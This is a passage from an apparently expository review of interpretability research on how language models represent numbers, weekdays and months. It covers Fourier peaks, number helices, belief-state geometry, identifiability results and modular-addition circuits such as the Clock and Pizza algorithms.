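The scores for different remainders reflect the limits of the linear classifier as well as what the embedding contains. In the Transformer trained with Muon, κ is 85 for the last digit but only 64 for the remainder after division by 5, an accuracy of about 71 percent. The last digit determines that remainder, so the embedding must contain more information about it than the classifier can extract. A linear classifier can group 2 with 7 and 3 with 8 only if each pair lies in one region, and the model may not arrange the digits that way.

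### What the models learn from text

To find out where the readable digits come from, Fu and colleagues removed different kinds of information from training while keeping the Transformer and the Muon optimizer fixed.

| Restriction during training | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| At most 8 numbers can interact | 77 |
| At most 2 numbers can interact | 53 |
| No two numbers can interact | 45 |
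| Context of 64 tokens | 72 |
| Context of 8 tokens | 52 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 41 |
| Numbers swapped for a run of numbers from other documents | 29 |
| Every number replaced by a random draw from the overall frequencies | about 0 |

The peaks appeared under every restriction. Random replacement is the most informative case because it preserves how common each number is but removes every other clue to its meaning. The model still learned the peaks but not the digits, so number frequencies are enough to produce the peaks but not readable remainders.

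The other rows suggest that the model learns about digits both from the words around a number and from other numbers. Swapping in numbers from other documents keeps the sequences of numbers realistic but breaks their connection with the text, and κ falls to 29. Preventing numbers from interacting keeps the connection with the text, and κ falls to 45. This restriction also shortens the context, because it cuts each text midway between numbers. We therefore can't attribute the whole drop to the missing interaction.

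Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned two of these models on six-digit and nine-digit addition. The unrestricted model learned much faster than the one trained on randomly drawn numbers. The remainders that can be read from its representations may have helped, but the second model also had no chance to learn anything else that text can teach about numbers.

### Agreement among released models

Agreement is stronger among released models, which are mostly larger and were trained on far more text. Fu and colleagues tested eight of them, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. For remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, κ was above 98 in all eight models, but it varied widely for other divisors.

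| Model | κ, last digit | κ, remainder by 3 | κ, remainder by 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 100 | −4 | −9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100 | 34 | −7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100 | 74 | −10 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100 | 100 | −10 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 100 | 99 | 6 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 100 | 49 | −8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 100 | 99 | 84 |

So a finding about last digits in one of these models would probably hold for the others, but a finding about multiples of 3 might not. Size explains part of the difference between models, as the three Llama models show, but Mamba-2.8B does much better on remainders after division by 3 than the larger Falcon-Mamba-7B.

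A linear classifier can succeed on two models that arrange their numbers differently. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compares the arrangements directly, using RSA on the number embeddings of eight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. For every pair of models, the arrangements were more similar for numbers than for 1,000 randomly chosen word pieces, although some models, especially the Phi ones, were less similar to the rest. The weekday circle lacks such a direct comparison between models from different developers.

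The group also ranked the frequencies in each model by strength, and the same 63 were the strongest in all eight models. They chose 63 because it was the longest list with perfect agreement, so perfect agreement at that length was guaranteed. The length is still informative because agreement was lower for random word pieces over a list that long.

The pattern has at least one exception, OLMo 2 32B. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) used a classifier built from sine waves to read the exact value of a number from most models' embeddings. The classifier did poorly on OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little of the wave pattern. Yet the model made errors on only 0.05 percent of additions and 0.37 percent of subtractions, so a model can be good at arithmetic without the usual pattern in its embeddings.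 OLMo 2 32B might build the waves in its later layers or add in some other way. The later study of eight models left out models above 30 billion parameters for lack of hardware, so its claim of near-universality doesn't cover OLMo 2 32B.

Štefánik and colleagues also tried a sine-wave classifier on weekdays and months. They fitted it to all the days or months but one and checked whether it could identify the missing one. In each of six models, its best result was 6 of the 7 days and 11 of the 12 months. The only errors were on the first item in each list, which they suspect reflects a limitation of the classifier. The result is good evidence of a regular order but not of a closed ring, because the classifier also identified 5 to 8 of the words "one" to "ten", which don't form a cycle.

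### When does addition lead to the same representation?

Fu and colleagues also trained Transformers only on addition, using two optimizers and two random seeds for each. In one task, the numbers had up to nine digits, which the tokenizer split into groups of three. All the runs developed peaks at the expected periods and had nearly perfect scores for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10.

In the other task, every number and every sum was below 1,000 and so fitted in one token. The position of the peaks depended on the optimizer and the seed, and accuracy on remainders stayed near chance. With AdamW, the model trained from only one of the two seeds eventually learned to add pairs it hadn't seen in training.

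Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to carrying. To add 1,700 and 2,600, a model with three-digit tokens has to add 700 and 600, write 300 and carry 1. Each output token therefore follows the rule

output = (first token + second token + carry) mod 1000,

where mod 1000 means the remainder after division by 1,000. Remainders by 2, 5 and 10 are useful parts of this calculation because all three numbers divide 1,000. In the shorter task, no sum reaches 1,000, so nothing wraps around and the model has no particular reason to learn remainders.

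Nine-digit and three-digit addition differ in more than carrying, but Fu and colleagues also ran an experiment that kept the task the same. They trained models on six-digit addition with two tokenizers. The model whose tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits learned the usual peaks and remainders, while the model that received most numbers as single tokens learned neither.

The number base also matters. Training on six-digit addition in base 15 produced readable remainders by 3, 5 and 15. Training in base 16 produced no readable remainders, and the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model can split the problem into two smaller ones in bases 10 and 15 because each is a product of two different primes, whereas 16 is a power of 2. Periods 2, 5 and 10 therefore depend on numbers being written in base 10 and are not a universal way for networks to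 represent quantity.

In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small Transformers on three-digit addition, varying the input and output tokens separately and using ten seeds per setting. Models that wrote the answer one digit at a time learned reliably, but models that wrote it as a single token did not. This was much the same whether the input consisted of digits or whole numbers.

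The output format also changed what the models represented. The group used linear classifiers to read the answer's three digits at the equals sign, just before the model begins to write. They had reversed the digit order to put the units first. Only the units digit was readable in models that wrote single digits, with the other two near chance, while all three were readable by the last layer in models that wrote whole numbers. Input format had some effect too. Among the best checkpoints with whole-number answers, average accuracy was 99 percent with digit inputs and 85 percent with whole-number inputs.

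Llama 3, Pythia and OLMo 2 give multi-digit numbers their own tokens, but Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 split them into digits. A comparison of a thousand number embeddings can therefore include only the first group. Those models share a tokenizer design that could be partly responsible for their agreement, which limits how far we can generalise from it.

### The number helix

Embeddings are only a model's starting point. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied activations in three language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, as they added numbers from 0 to 99. They propose that each model represents a number *a* as a generalised helix:

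*h*(*a*) = *C* × [ *a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100 ].

The matrix *C* maps these nine quantities into the model's activation space. With a single period, the formula describes a helix, like a coiled spring. The position around the coil gives the number's remainder when divided by the period, and the position along it gives the number's size. The full formula has four circles that share one straight axis. The circle of period 10 tracks the last digit, and the circle of period 100 completes one turn between 0 and 100.

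To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran it on an addition problem, replaced the activation for the first number with the helix's approximation of the activation for a different number, and measured how much the score of the new answer rose. The helix raised it by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the new number's real activation, 6.1 for the nine largest principal components and 3.1 for a polynomial with nine terms. The helix also worked for numbers left out of the fit, but not when they shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain its success.

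The same kind of test supported the helix in Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. At the final token, where the model prepares its answer, a helix for the sum fitted less well in Llama than in GPT-J or Pythia, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama may use additional methods. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) report in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B uses these base-10 waves even to add months and weekdays. The helix is an incomplete account of numbers even in GPT-J, where it did worse than the principal components on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5.

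The choice of periods also depends somewhat on how many numbers are analyzed. In GPT-J, the peak at period 2 was clear with 360 numbers but vanished with 361. The Fourier transform of an odd number of points has no wave with a period of exactly 2, so a peak can weaken or disappear without any change in the model. Kantamneni and Tegmark kept period 2 because it improved the intervention results.

The matrix *C* is fitted separately to each model and can give the circles different sizes. Finding a helix in all three models is therefore evidence that they arrange numbers in the same way, but not that the distances between numbers are the same.

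Models that both show a circle of digits may still use it differently. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) looked for the directions that control the answer in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 4 12B. In each model, they learned a small subspace where replacing one prompt's coordinates with another's changes the answer to that of the other prompt. They then repeated the replacement with only the 11 directions most closely aligned with the Fourier waves. These recovered about 84 percent of the full effect in Llama but only 23 percent in Gemma, although Gemma's activations also show a clear ring of last digits. Setting the waves directly to a chosen number made that number the top prediction in 52 percent of trials in Llama but only about 5 percent in Gemma, close to chance.

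The two models differ in tokenization as well as training. Llama produces a two-digit answer in one step, while Gemma writes it digit by digit, so they may need different information when tested. But a researcher who saw only the ring of digits in each model could not predict that steering along it works in Llama and fails in Gemma.

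## Why would separately trained models arrive at the same shape?

There are three main accounts of why separately trained models represent days, months and numbers in similar shapes. One derives the shapes from how often words occur together in text. Another derives them from what a model has to keep track of to predict the next word. The third concerns how different two models' activations can be if their outputs are the same.

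### How word counts can draw a circle

English text mentions January near February more often than near August. Karkada and colleagues measured such tendencies in Wikipedia. Let *P*ᵢⱼ be how often words *i* and *j* occur within 16 words of each other, and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ how often each occurs at all. Their measure is

*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ).

The entry of *M* for two words is 0 when they occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive when they do so more often. Methods such as Word2Vec learn a vector for each word, and the dot products between these vectors approximate *M*. The principal components of the vectors therefore come from the eigenvectors of *M*. Each eigenvector is a pattern of values across words that *M* only rescales, and the scaling factor, or eigenvalue, measures how far the words spread along that component.

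Suppose that for weekdays *M* depends only on the gap between two days, and equals 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at gaps of 0, 1, 2 and 3 days. (Sunday and Monday are one day apart, so no gap exceeds 3.) Number the days *j* = 0 to 6 and take a wave that completes *k* cycles a week, cos(2π*kj*/7). Its values *g* days before and *g* days after any given day add up to 2 cos(2π*kg*/7) times its value on that day. Multiplying the wave by *M* therefore gives the same wave, scaled by

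λₖ = 1 + 1.2 cos(2π*k*/7) + 0.6 cos(4π*k*/7) + 0.2 cos(6π*k*/7).

The sine wave with the same *k* has the same eigenvalue, so the waves come in pairs, and each pair spans a plane.

| Cycles per week | Eigenvalue | Share of variance after centring | Where the days lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | removed by centring | All at the same value |
| 1 | 1.43, twice | 72% | A ring in calendar order |
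| 2 | 0.32, twice | 16% | A ring on which each day is two steps from the day before |
| 3 | 0.25, twice | 12% | A ring on which each day is three steps from the day before |

In the leading plane, day *j* is at 0.64 × (cos(2π*j*/7), sin(2π*j*/7)), so the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle in calendar order.

The symmetry guarantees waves, but the leading wave need not follow calendar order. If the values at gaps of 1, 2 and 3 days were 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the eigenvalues would be the same, but the leading ring would put Monday between Wednesday and Saturday. The leading wave follows calendar order when words for nearby times occur together most. Karkada and colleagues found that *M* falls off roughly exponentially with the time between two months or two years, and proved that the slowest waves then have the largest eigenvalues. The faster waves add bends, which would explain why the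 weekday and month circles in Mistral 7B curve up and down in a third dimension.

They compared these predictions with word vectors built from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and with activations in Gemma 2 2B. In both, the months form a closed loop and the years an open curve, as predicted. "May" is out of place in the word vectors because it is also a verb, but in Gemma it joins the loop when the prompt makes clear that it is a month. The theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves fairly well, but usually not their absolute sizes. The only other neural model they tested was EmbeddingGemma, on US states. It belongs to the same family as Gemma 2 2B, so the results don't show that the theory holds for models from other developers.

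The theory also suggests a new test. In the word vectors, the curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers heavily. If irregularities in the text distort the shape, models trained on similar text should share those distortions. They would then agree on the distances between points, including any uneven gaps between weekdays, as well as on the arrangement.

### The circle survives without its most obvious cause

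Karkada and colleagues next set *M* to zero for every pair of months, as if months occurred together only by chance. This is roughly equivalent to deleting every sentence that mentions two months. When they rebuilt the word vectors with 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order. However, they edited the table of counts and did not retrain a language model.

The circle survives erasing the links among the months because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August". In a simplified model where every word is most common at some time of year, the eigenvalue of the yearly wave grows with the number of seasonal words. Erasing the links among the twelve months changes only 144 entries of a very large table, so it hardly affects that wave. In the experiments, ten seasonal words were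 enough to put the months in order, but the words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

This makes recurrence much less surprising. Two collections of text could differ in how they mention months together and still produce the same circle, as long as both describe a world with seasons. The circle for weekdays may be less robust, since fewer words seem to depend on the day of the week than on the season, but Karkada and colleagues didn't test weekdays.

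### The same text can lead to different shapes

Word statistics alone don't determine the shape. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders to compress and reconstruct a list of which of 10,000 common words appear in a Wikipedia passage. When the compressed list had 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle. The autoencoder had to share dimensions among words, and it gave "December" and "Christmas" similar directions, so the presence of one helped to reconstruct the other.

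With more dimensions, the months moved to perpendicular directions and the circle disappeared, even though the text was the same. Roman numerals stayed in order up to a higher number of dimensions. In a simpler test with twelve artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle, the autoencoder arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it put them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own axis. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours the shared arrangement because giving every word its own direction takes larger weights overall.

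Two models could therefore be trained on the same text and form different shapes because they differ in width or training settings. Language models represent far more words and concepts than they have dimensions, which may be why circles are common in them. But these autoencoders ignore word order and are much simpler than a language model, so we can't use them to predict the width at which a transformer would lose its weekday circle.

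Shapes can also come from the task. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to answer questions such as whether Seattle is north-west of Denver, for 1,000 US cities. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated in the data. The network still learned a map, and a linear probe explained 98% of the variance in the locations of cities it had not been fitted on (*R*² = 0.98). The network needs positions on the map to calculate its answers, and networks trained on clock arithmetic form circles for the same reason.

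For weekdays, both explanations lead to a circle in calendar order. GPT-2 has the circle but can't do weekday arithmetic, which suggests that text statistics are enough to produce it. In models that can do the arithmetic, such as Mistral 7B, the circle could come from either source or both.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) describes how a circle can also arise from separate features that are active on overlapping dates. Suppose a model has twelve month features, and a date in late January activates both the January and February features. Neighbouring dates then have similar activations even if the twelve directions are unrelated. The paper identifies twelve month features in a sparse autoencoder for Gemini and tests for this effect using only how strongly each feature is active, not its direction. If two models both have a circle of dates, it may therefore come from overlapping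 one-dimensional features in one model and from a circular arrangement of directions in the other.

### What a model has to keep track of

Word counts treat every occurrence of "Tuesday" alike, but a language model's activations depend on context. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) derive shapes for activations in context. They assume that the text comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each move. The best possible predictor keeps a list η of how likely each hidden state is, called its belief state. After seeing token *x*, it updates the list to

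η′ = η*T*ₓ / (sum of the entries of η*T*ₓ),

where *T*ₓ contains the probabilities of emitting *x* while moving from one state to another.

One example process emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats this cycle forever. A predictor that starts at an unknown point in the cycle has to work out which step comes next.

| Tokens seen | Next step is "emit 0" | Next step is "emit 1" | Next step is "random bit" | Chance that the next token is 1 |
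|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After "1, 0" and after "0, 1", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the token after that is certain to be 0 if the context was "0, 1", and has a one in four chance of being 0 if it was "1, 0". A good predictor therefore has to distinguish the two contexts, even though its next prediction is the same for both. Each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty, and Shai and colleagues expected a trained transformer to contain a linear copy of this layout. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains that the layout is meaningful because contexts with nearby belief states lead to similar predictions about the whole future.

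Their main test was a three-state process called Mess3, whose belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. They trained a transformer on its output and found a plane in the 64-dimensional activations that reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which belief state went with which context, the same procedure mapped every point to the middle of the triangle, so the fractal is not an artefact of the fit. Another process has 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same next-token prediction. For this process, distances in the fitted layout followed the distances between belief states (*R*² of 0.95) much more closely than the distances between next-token predictions (0.31). The layout was spread across several layers and was missing from the last one, so comparing two models at a single layer could miss a shape that both contain.

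### Do other architectures learn the same belief states?

In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained a transformer and three kinds of recurrent network, including an LSTM, on each of four processes. All 16 trained networks learned the predicted layout, which untrained networks lacked. Three of the four processes have no exact finite hidden Markov model, but each has a compact description in a more general mathematics borrowed from quantum theory. The networks matched the compact description much better than they matched a large conventional approximation.

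For transformers and LSTMs, the angles between belief states matched the theory with an *R*² of 0.99 to 1.00. But Riechers and colleagues measured the angles after fitting a linear map from the activations to the correct belief states. So the result shows that the networks contain the same information in linear form, but not that the distances in their original activations agree. They also used only one random seed for each combination.

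The LSTM doesn't always succeed. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that on another inference task, a probe read the correct amount of uncertainty from Mamba's final layer with an *R*² of 0.40, but from an LSTM with only 0.004. As with the last digits of numbers, an architecture seems to acquire the shared structure only if it learns the task well enough. Successful architectures can still differ in how they compute that structure. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) treats the final belief layout as independent of architecture, and interprets a transformer's attention as moving information to build it up.

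The theory also holds in large language models that never trained on these processes. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six Qwen, Llama and Gemma models prompts of 20,000 letters, each generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models. Late in the prompt, linear probes could recover the belief state from the activations. At the best layer, *R*² was between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process, but it was very low when the belief states were shuffled.

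These models probably only approximate the ideal predictor. Qwen3.5-9B's final predictions were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters, although the model's activations contained enough information to do better. The probes were also separate for each model and sequence, so the results compare each model with a known answer, not directly with the other models.

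Nobody knows the hidden process that generates ordinary text, so we can't calculate a weekday circle from this theory as we can from word counts. The theory suggests only that "Monday" and "Tuesday" should be close together to the extent that similar text tends to follow them.

### When do equal outputs force equal representations?

The third account needs no assumptions about the text. Most language models calculate the probability of the next token *y* after a context *x* as

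*p*(*y* | *x*) ∝ exp( *f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*) ),

where *f*(*x*) is the activation after the last layer and *g*(*y*) is an output vector for each token. Comparing any token with a fixed reference token *y*₀ gives

log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*(*y*₀ | *x*) = *f*(*x*) · ( *g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀) ).

If a second model, with activations *f*′ and output vectors *g*′, always gives the same probabilities, the left side is the same for both models, so the right sides are equal too. Let the activations have *m* dimensions, and let the columns of *L* be the difference vectors of *m* tokens in the first model and the columns of *L*′ be those of the same tokens in the second. Then *L*ᵀ*f*(*x*) = *L*′ᵀ*f*′(*x*) for every context *x*. If *L* is invertible, *f*(*x*) = *A f*′(*x*), where the matrix *A* is the same for all contexts. *A* is also invertible if the first model's activations span all *m* dimensions.

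*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) showed that this conclusion holds for a large family of models. The requirement that *L* be invertible is usually easy to meet, because language models have many more tokens (about 50,000 in GPT-2) than dimensions.

If one model had a weekday circle in its last layer, the theorem would guarantee that the other had an ellipse with the days in the same order around it. The ellipse could be very thin, so the distances between days could differ a lot between the models. The theorem also requires both models to have the same tokens and the same width, which rules out most pairs from different developers. It doesn't cover earlier layers, such as layer 8 of Mistral 7B, where researchers found the weekday circle.

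### Nearly equal outputs are not enough

Separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities, so Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied models whose probabilities are close in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. Next-token training reduces this same measure between the model and the text. The researchers proved that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small while no linear map comes close to turning one model's activations into the other's.

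Two models can make nearly the same predictions while arranging the weekdays differently. Suppose one model places the days on a ring in calendar order, while the other has a ring on which Tuesday lies between Friday and Saturday, with its output vectors arranged the same way. In a sentence where the next word is clearly "Tuesday", both give "Tuesday" a probability of 99.9 percent. They differ only in how they divide the remaining 0.1 percent. The first gives most of it to Monday and Wednesday, and the second to Friday and Saturday. Making the output vectors longer shrinks this difference without changing the rings. In a numerical example by Nielsen and colleagues, lengthening the output vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average CCA correlation between the activations stayed near 0.001.

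They also found reordered clusters in trained image classifiers with two-dimensional activations. Trucks were between cars and ships in one run, and between cars and horses in another. The two runs were about equally accurate, but the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so they are an example of reordering but not of nearly equal outputs. Two dimensions also leave little room for a classifier to place every class near all the classes it resembles.

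A stricter kind of closeness does guarantee similar activations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the models' logits, the scores *f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*) before they become probabilities. If *d* is the root-mean-square distance between the two models' logit vectors, then

average CCA correlation ≥ 1 − *d*² / (*m*μ),

where μ is the variance of the first model's logits along the weakest of their *m* directions. In principle a small KL divergence also limits *d*, but the limit depends on the smallest probability that either model gives to any token. With 50,000 tokens, that probability is at most 1/50,000, and *d*² could be at least 23 million times the KL divergence. Even a high average correlation might not cover the weekday circle. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, losing both dimensions of the circle would lower the average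 by only 0.0005.

Developers often train a small model (the student) to imitate the probabilities of a larger one (the teacher). In the same study, image models trained this way named bird species as accurately as their teacher. But a linear classifier could hardly read attributes such as crest colour from the students' activations, although it could from the teacher's. Students trained to match the teacher's logits kept most of this information. So copying a model's probabilities closely enough to get the same answers doesn't guarantee that the copy has the same features.

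Identifiability alone is thus a weak explanation for shared weekday circles, but it explains more when combined with the text statistics. In many sentences several days are plausible, and a good model has to get their relative probabilities right, which limits how it can arrange the days. Larger networks may also tend towards more similar solutions. In small experiments with twenty seeds per width, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks had more similar outputs and activations.

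### Is it just the same web text?

Developers train public language models largely on web text, so the training sets probably share many documents. Agreement between Llama and Mistral could therefore come from this shared data, and would then be weak evidence about how networks in general represent the world. The peaks in number embeddings, for example, reflect a pattern in the text that every model reproduces without much understanding.

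"The same data" can mean the same documents or just the same regularities. The month experiments suggest that the regularities matter more, since the circle still appears after a large change in how the months occur together. If that's right, two models trained on different English documents would both form the circle. A researcher can then expect a finding to hold in the next public model, because that model will also learn from text about weeks and seasons. But recurrence would be weaker evidence for the Platonic hypothesis, which concerns models trained on different kinds of data.

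Balcells and colleagues ran the closest existing control. They designed three of their four families of processes for the study, so the models are unlikely to have seen those three in training. The belief states must come from patterns in the prompt, although the models' ability to pick up such patterns could still come from shared web text. Riechers and colleagues tested the opposite case, with different architectures and identical data.

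Nobody seems to have measured how the weekday circle depends on the overlap between two models' training texts. The following experiments would help separate the causes. Each needs several seeds per condition to show how much two circles differ by chance.

| Possible cause | What to vary | What to keep the same | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared documents | Train on the same documents or on two sets with none in common | Architecture, size, type of text | Circles match less well when the documents differ |
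| Shared regularities | Replace each weekday in the text with a random one | Everything else | The circle disappears |
| Architecture | Transformer, Mamba or LSTM | Text and prediction accuracy | Circles match better within an architecture than between architectures |
| Capability | Compare early and late stages of training, and different sizes at equal accuracy | Text and architecture | Agreement rises with accuracy, whatever the size |

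Randomly replacing weekdays would repeat what Fu and colleagues did with numbers. A second experiment could delete only the passages that mention two different days. If the circle survived the deletion but not the random replacement, the order would be coming from other words, as it does for months. Neither experiment requires a large model, because GPT-2 small already has a clear weekday circle.

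## Do models that share a shape use it in the same way?

GPT-2 has a weekday circle but can't do weekday arithmetic, so finding a circle in a model doesn't tell us what the model does with it. Researchers usually test this by changing an activation inside the model and seeing how the output changes. Before they tried this on weekdays, they studied circles in networks that only add and are small enough to analyze completely.

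### Two ways to add on a circle

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add on a clock with 59 hours. In many of these networks, the embeddings of the 59 numbers form several circles at once. A circle of frequency *k* places the number *n* at *kn*/59 of a full turn. With *k* = 1, the numbers 0 and 1 are neighbours, and with *k* = 17 they are seventeen places apart.

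Nanda and colleagues had already described a network that adds the angles of two numbers. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm. They also found another method, the Pizza algorithm, that starts from the same circle. On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 lies at 300 degrees and 3 at 90. The Clock algorithm adds them in three steps:

1. Write each number as a point on the circle: (cos 300°, sin 300°) = (0.5, −0.87) and (cos 90°, sin 90°) = (0, 1).
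2. Multiply the coordinates to add the angles, using cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B* and the matching rule for the sine. The result is (0.87, 0.5), which lies at 30 degrees.
3. Compare this point with the position of every possible answer. The best match is 1, which also lies at 30 degrees.

The Pizza algorithm replaces the multiplication with an average:

1. Write the numbers as the same two points.
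2. Take the point halfway between them, (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 15 degrees.
3. Double the angle to get 30 degrees.
4. Compare the result with every possible answer, as before.

Doubling works because all pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on one line through the centre. The midpoint of 0 and 1 also lies at 15 degrees. The midpoint of 6 and 7 lies on the opposite side, at 195 degrees, which doubles to 390, the same direction as 30. These lines divide the disc into slices, hence the name. A network can approximately double an angle by computing |*x*| − |*y*| for the midpoint, then doing the same with the axes turned by 45 degrees. For 10 + 3, this gives about 27 degrees, which is close enough to 30 to pick out 1. Ordinary ReLU neurons, which replace negative numbers with zero, can compute absolute values, so the network doesn't need to multiply.

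The two methods give each candidate answer *c* a different score. With *w* as the angle between neighbouring numbers,

Clock score = cos( *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) )

Pizza score = |cos( *w*(*a* − *b*)/2 )| × cos( *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) ).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is 0.97 for 0 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3. It is zero for numbers directly opposite each other on the clock, so 9 + 3, 8 + 2 and 10 + 4 all have their midpoint at the centre, although the three sums have different answers. A Pizza network therefore needs several circles with different frequencies, so that numbers nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

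Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention was fixed. Attention moves information between tokens and can also perform multiplication. Both transformers had nearly perfect circles in their embeddings. When the researchers kept only one circle of the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75 percent. The ordinary network behaved more like a Clock. As attention strength increased between these two extremes, networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher strength.

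By a strict test, only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, compared with 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. In others, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves.

### One algorithm or two?

Even networks that form circles often differ in their frequencies. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied networks trained on modular addition and related operations. They could describe the family of circuits that such networks learn, but which of these circuits a given network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. Even if two networks use their circles in the same way, circles with different frequencies can have a CKA similarity score of 0, as the weekday ring in calendar order and the one that takes two steps a day do.

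In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) relabel the numbers so that every circle has frequency 1, which makes neurons from different networks look much alike. They argue that all these networks follow an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. In a network, each frequency similarly gives some answers higher scores than others, and the correct answer is the one that scores highly on all of them. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of the clock.

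This account doesn't specify how a network computes each clue, so it is compatible with both Clock and Pizza. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock algorithm doesn't occur in practice. They examined the two kinds of network that Zhong and colleagues had released. For neurons of a single frequency, they plotted the inputs to the first layer after attention. A Clock should produce a ring at this stage, but both networks produced a filled disc, as expected from midpoints. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave nearly the same result for both designs.

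A third design, which receives the two embeddings side by side, produced a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The torus keeps the two circles separate, whereas the disc comes from adding their coordinates. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard the disc as a flattened torus, so they count all the networks as using the same class of shapes.

The disc is good evidence against a pure Clock, but the networks still differ. In one of Zhong and colleagues' example networks, the score for the correct answer depended strongly on the distance between the two inputs, while in the other it depended only weakly. These could be described as two algorithms or as two versions of one, depending on how much detail the description includes. Researchers agreed throughout that the embeddings contained circles, but they needed nearly three years to learn this much about how one-layer networks use them.

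### Moving a day around the circle

Language models are much harder to reverse-engineer, but researchers can still change an activation's position on a shape. Engels and colleagues used questions such as "Two days from Monday is". They fitted a circle to the activations at the token "Monday", moved the point to another day's position and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all questions. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token.

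They also tried positions in Mistral that no real weekday occupies, from the centre of the circle to twice its radius, and the model's answer depended mainly on the angle. The circle also doesn't seem to be an artefact of the arithmetic questions. They had earlier used a sparse autoencoder to find a plane from ordinary text. Intervening in that plane at layer 8 put the new answer ahead of the old one by an average of 2.0 logits. A plane fitted to the questions themselves did only slightly better, at 2.6.

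These experiments show that both models read the day from the circle, but not that either model adds by moving around it. A model that first converted Friday into the number 5 and then did ordinary addition would respond to the same swap in the same way.

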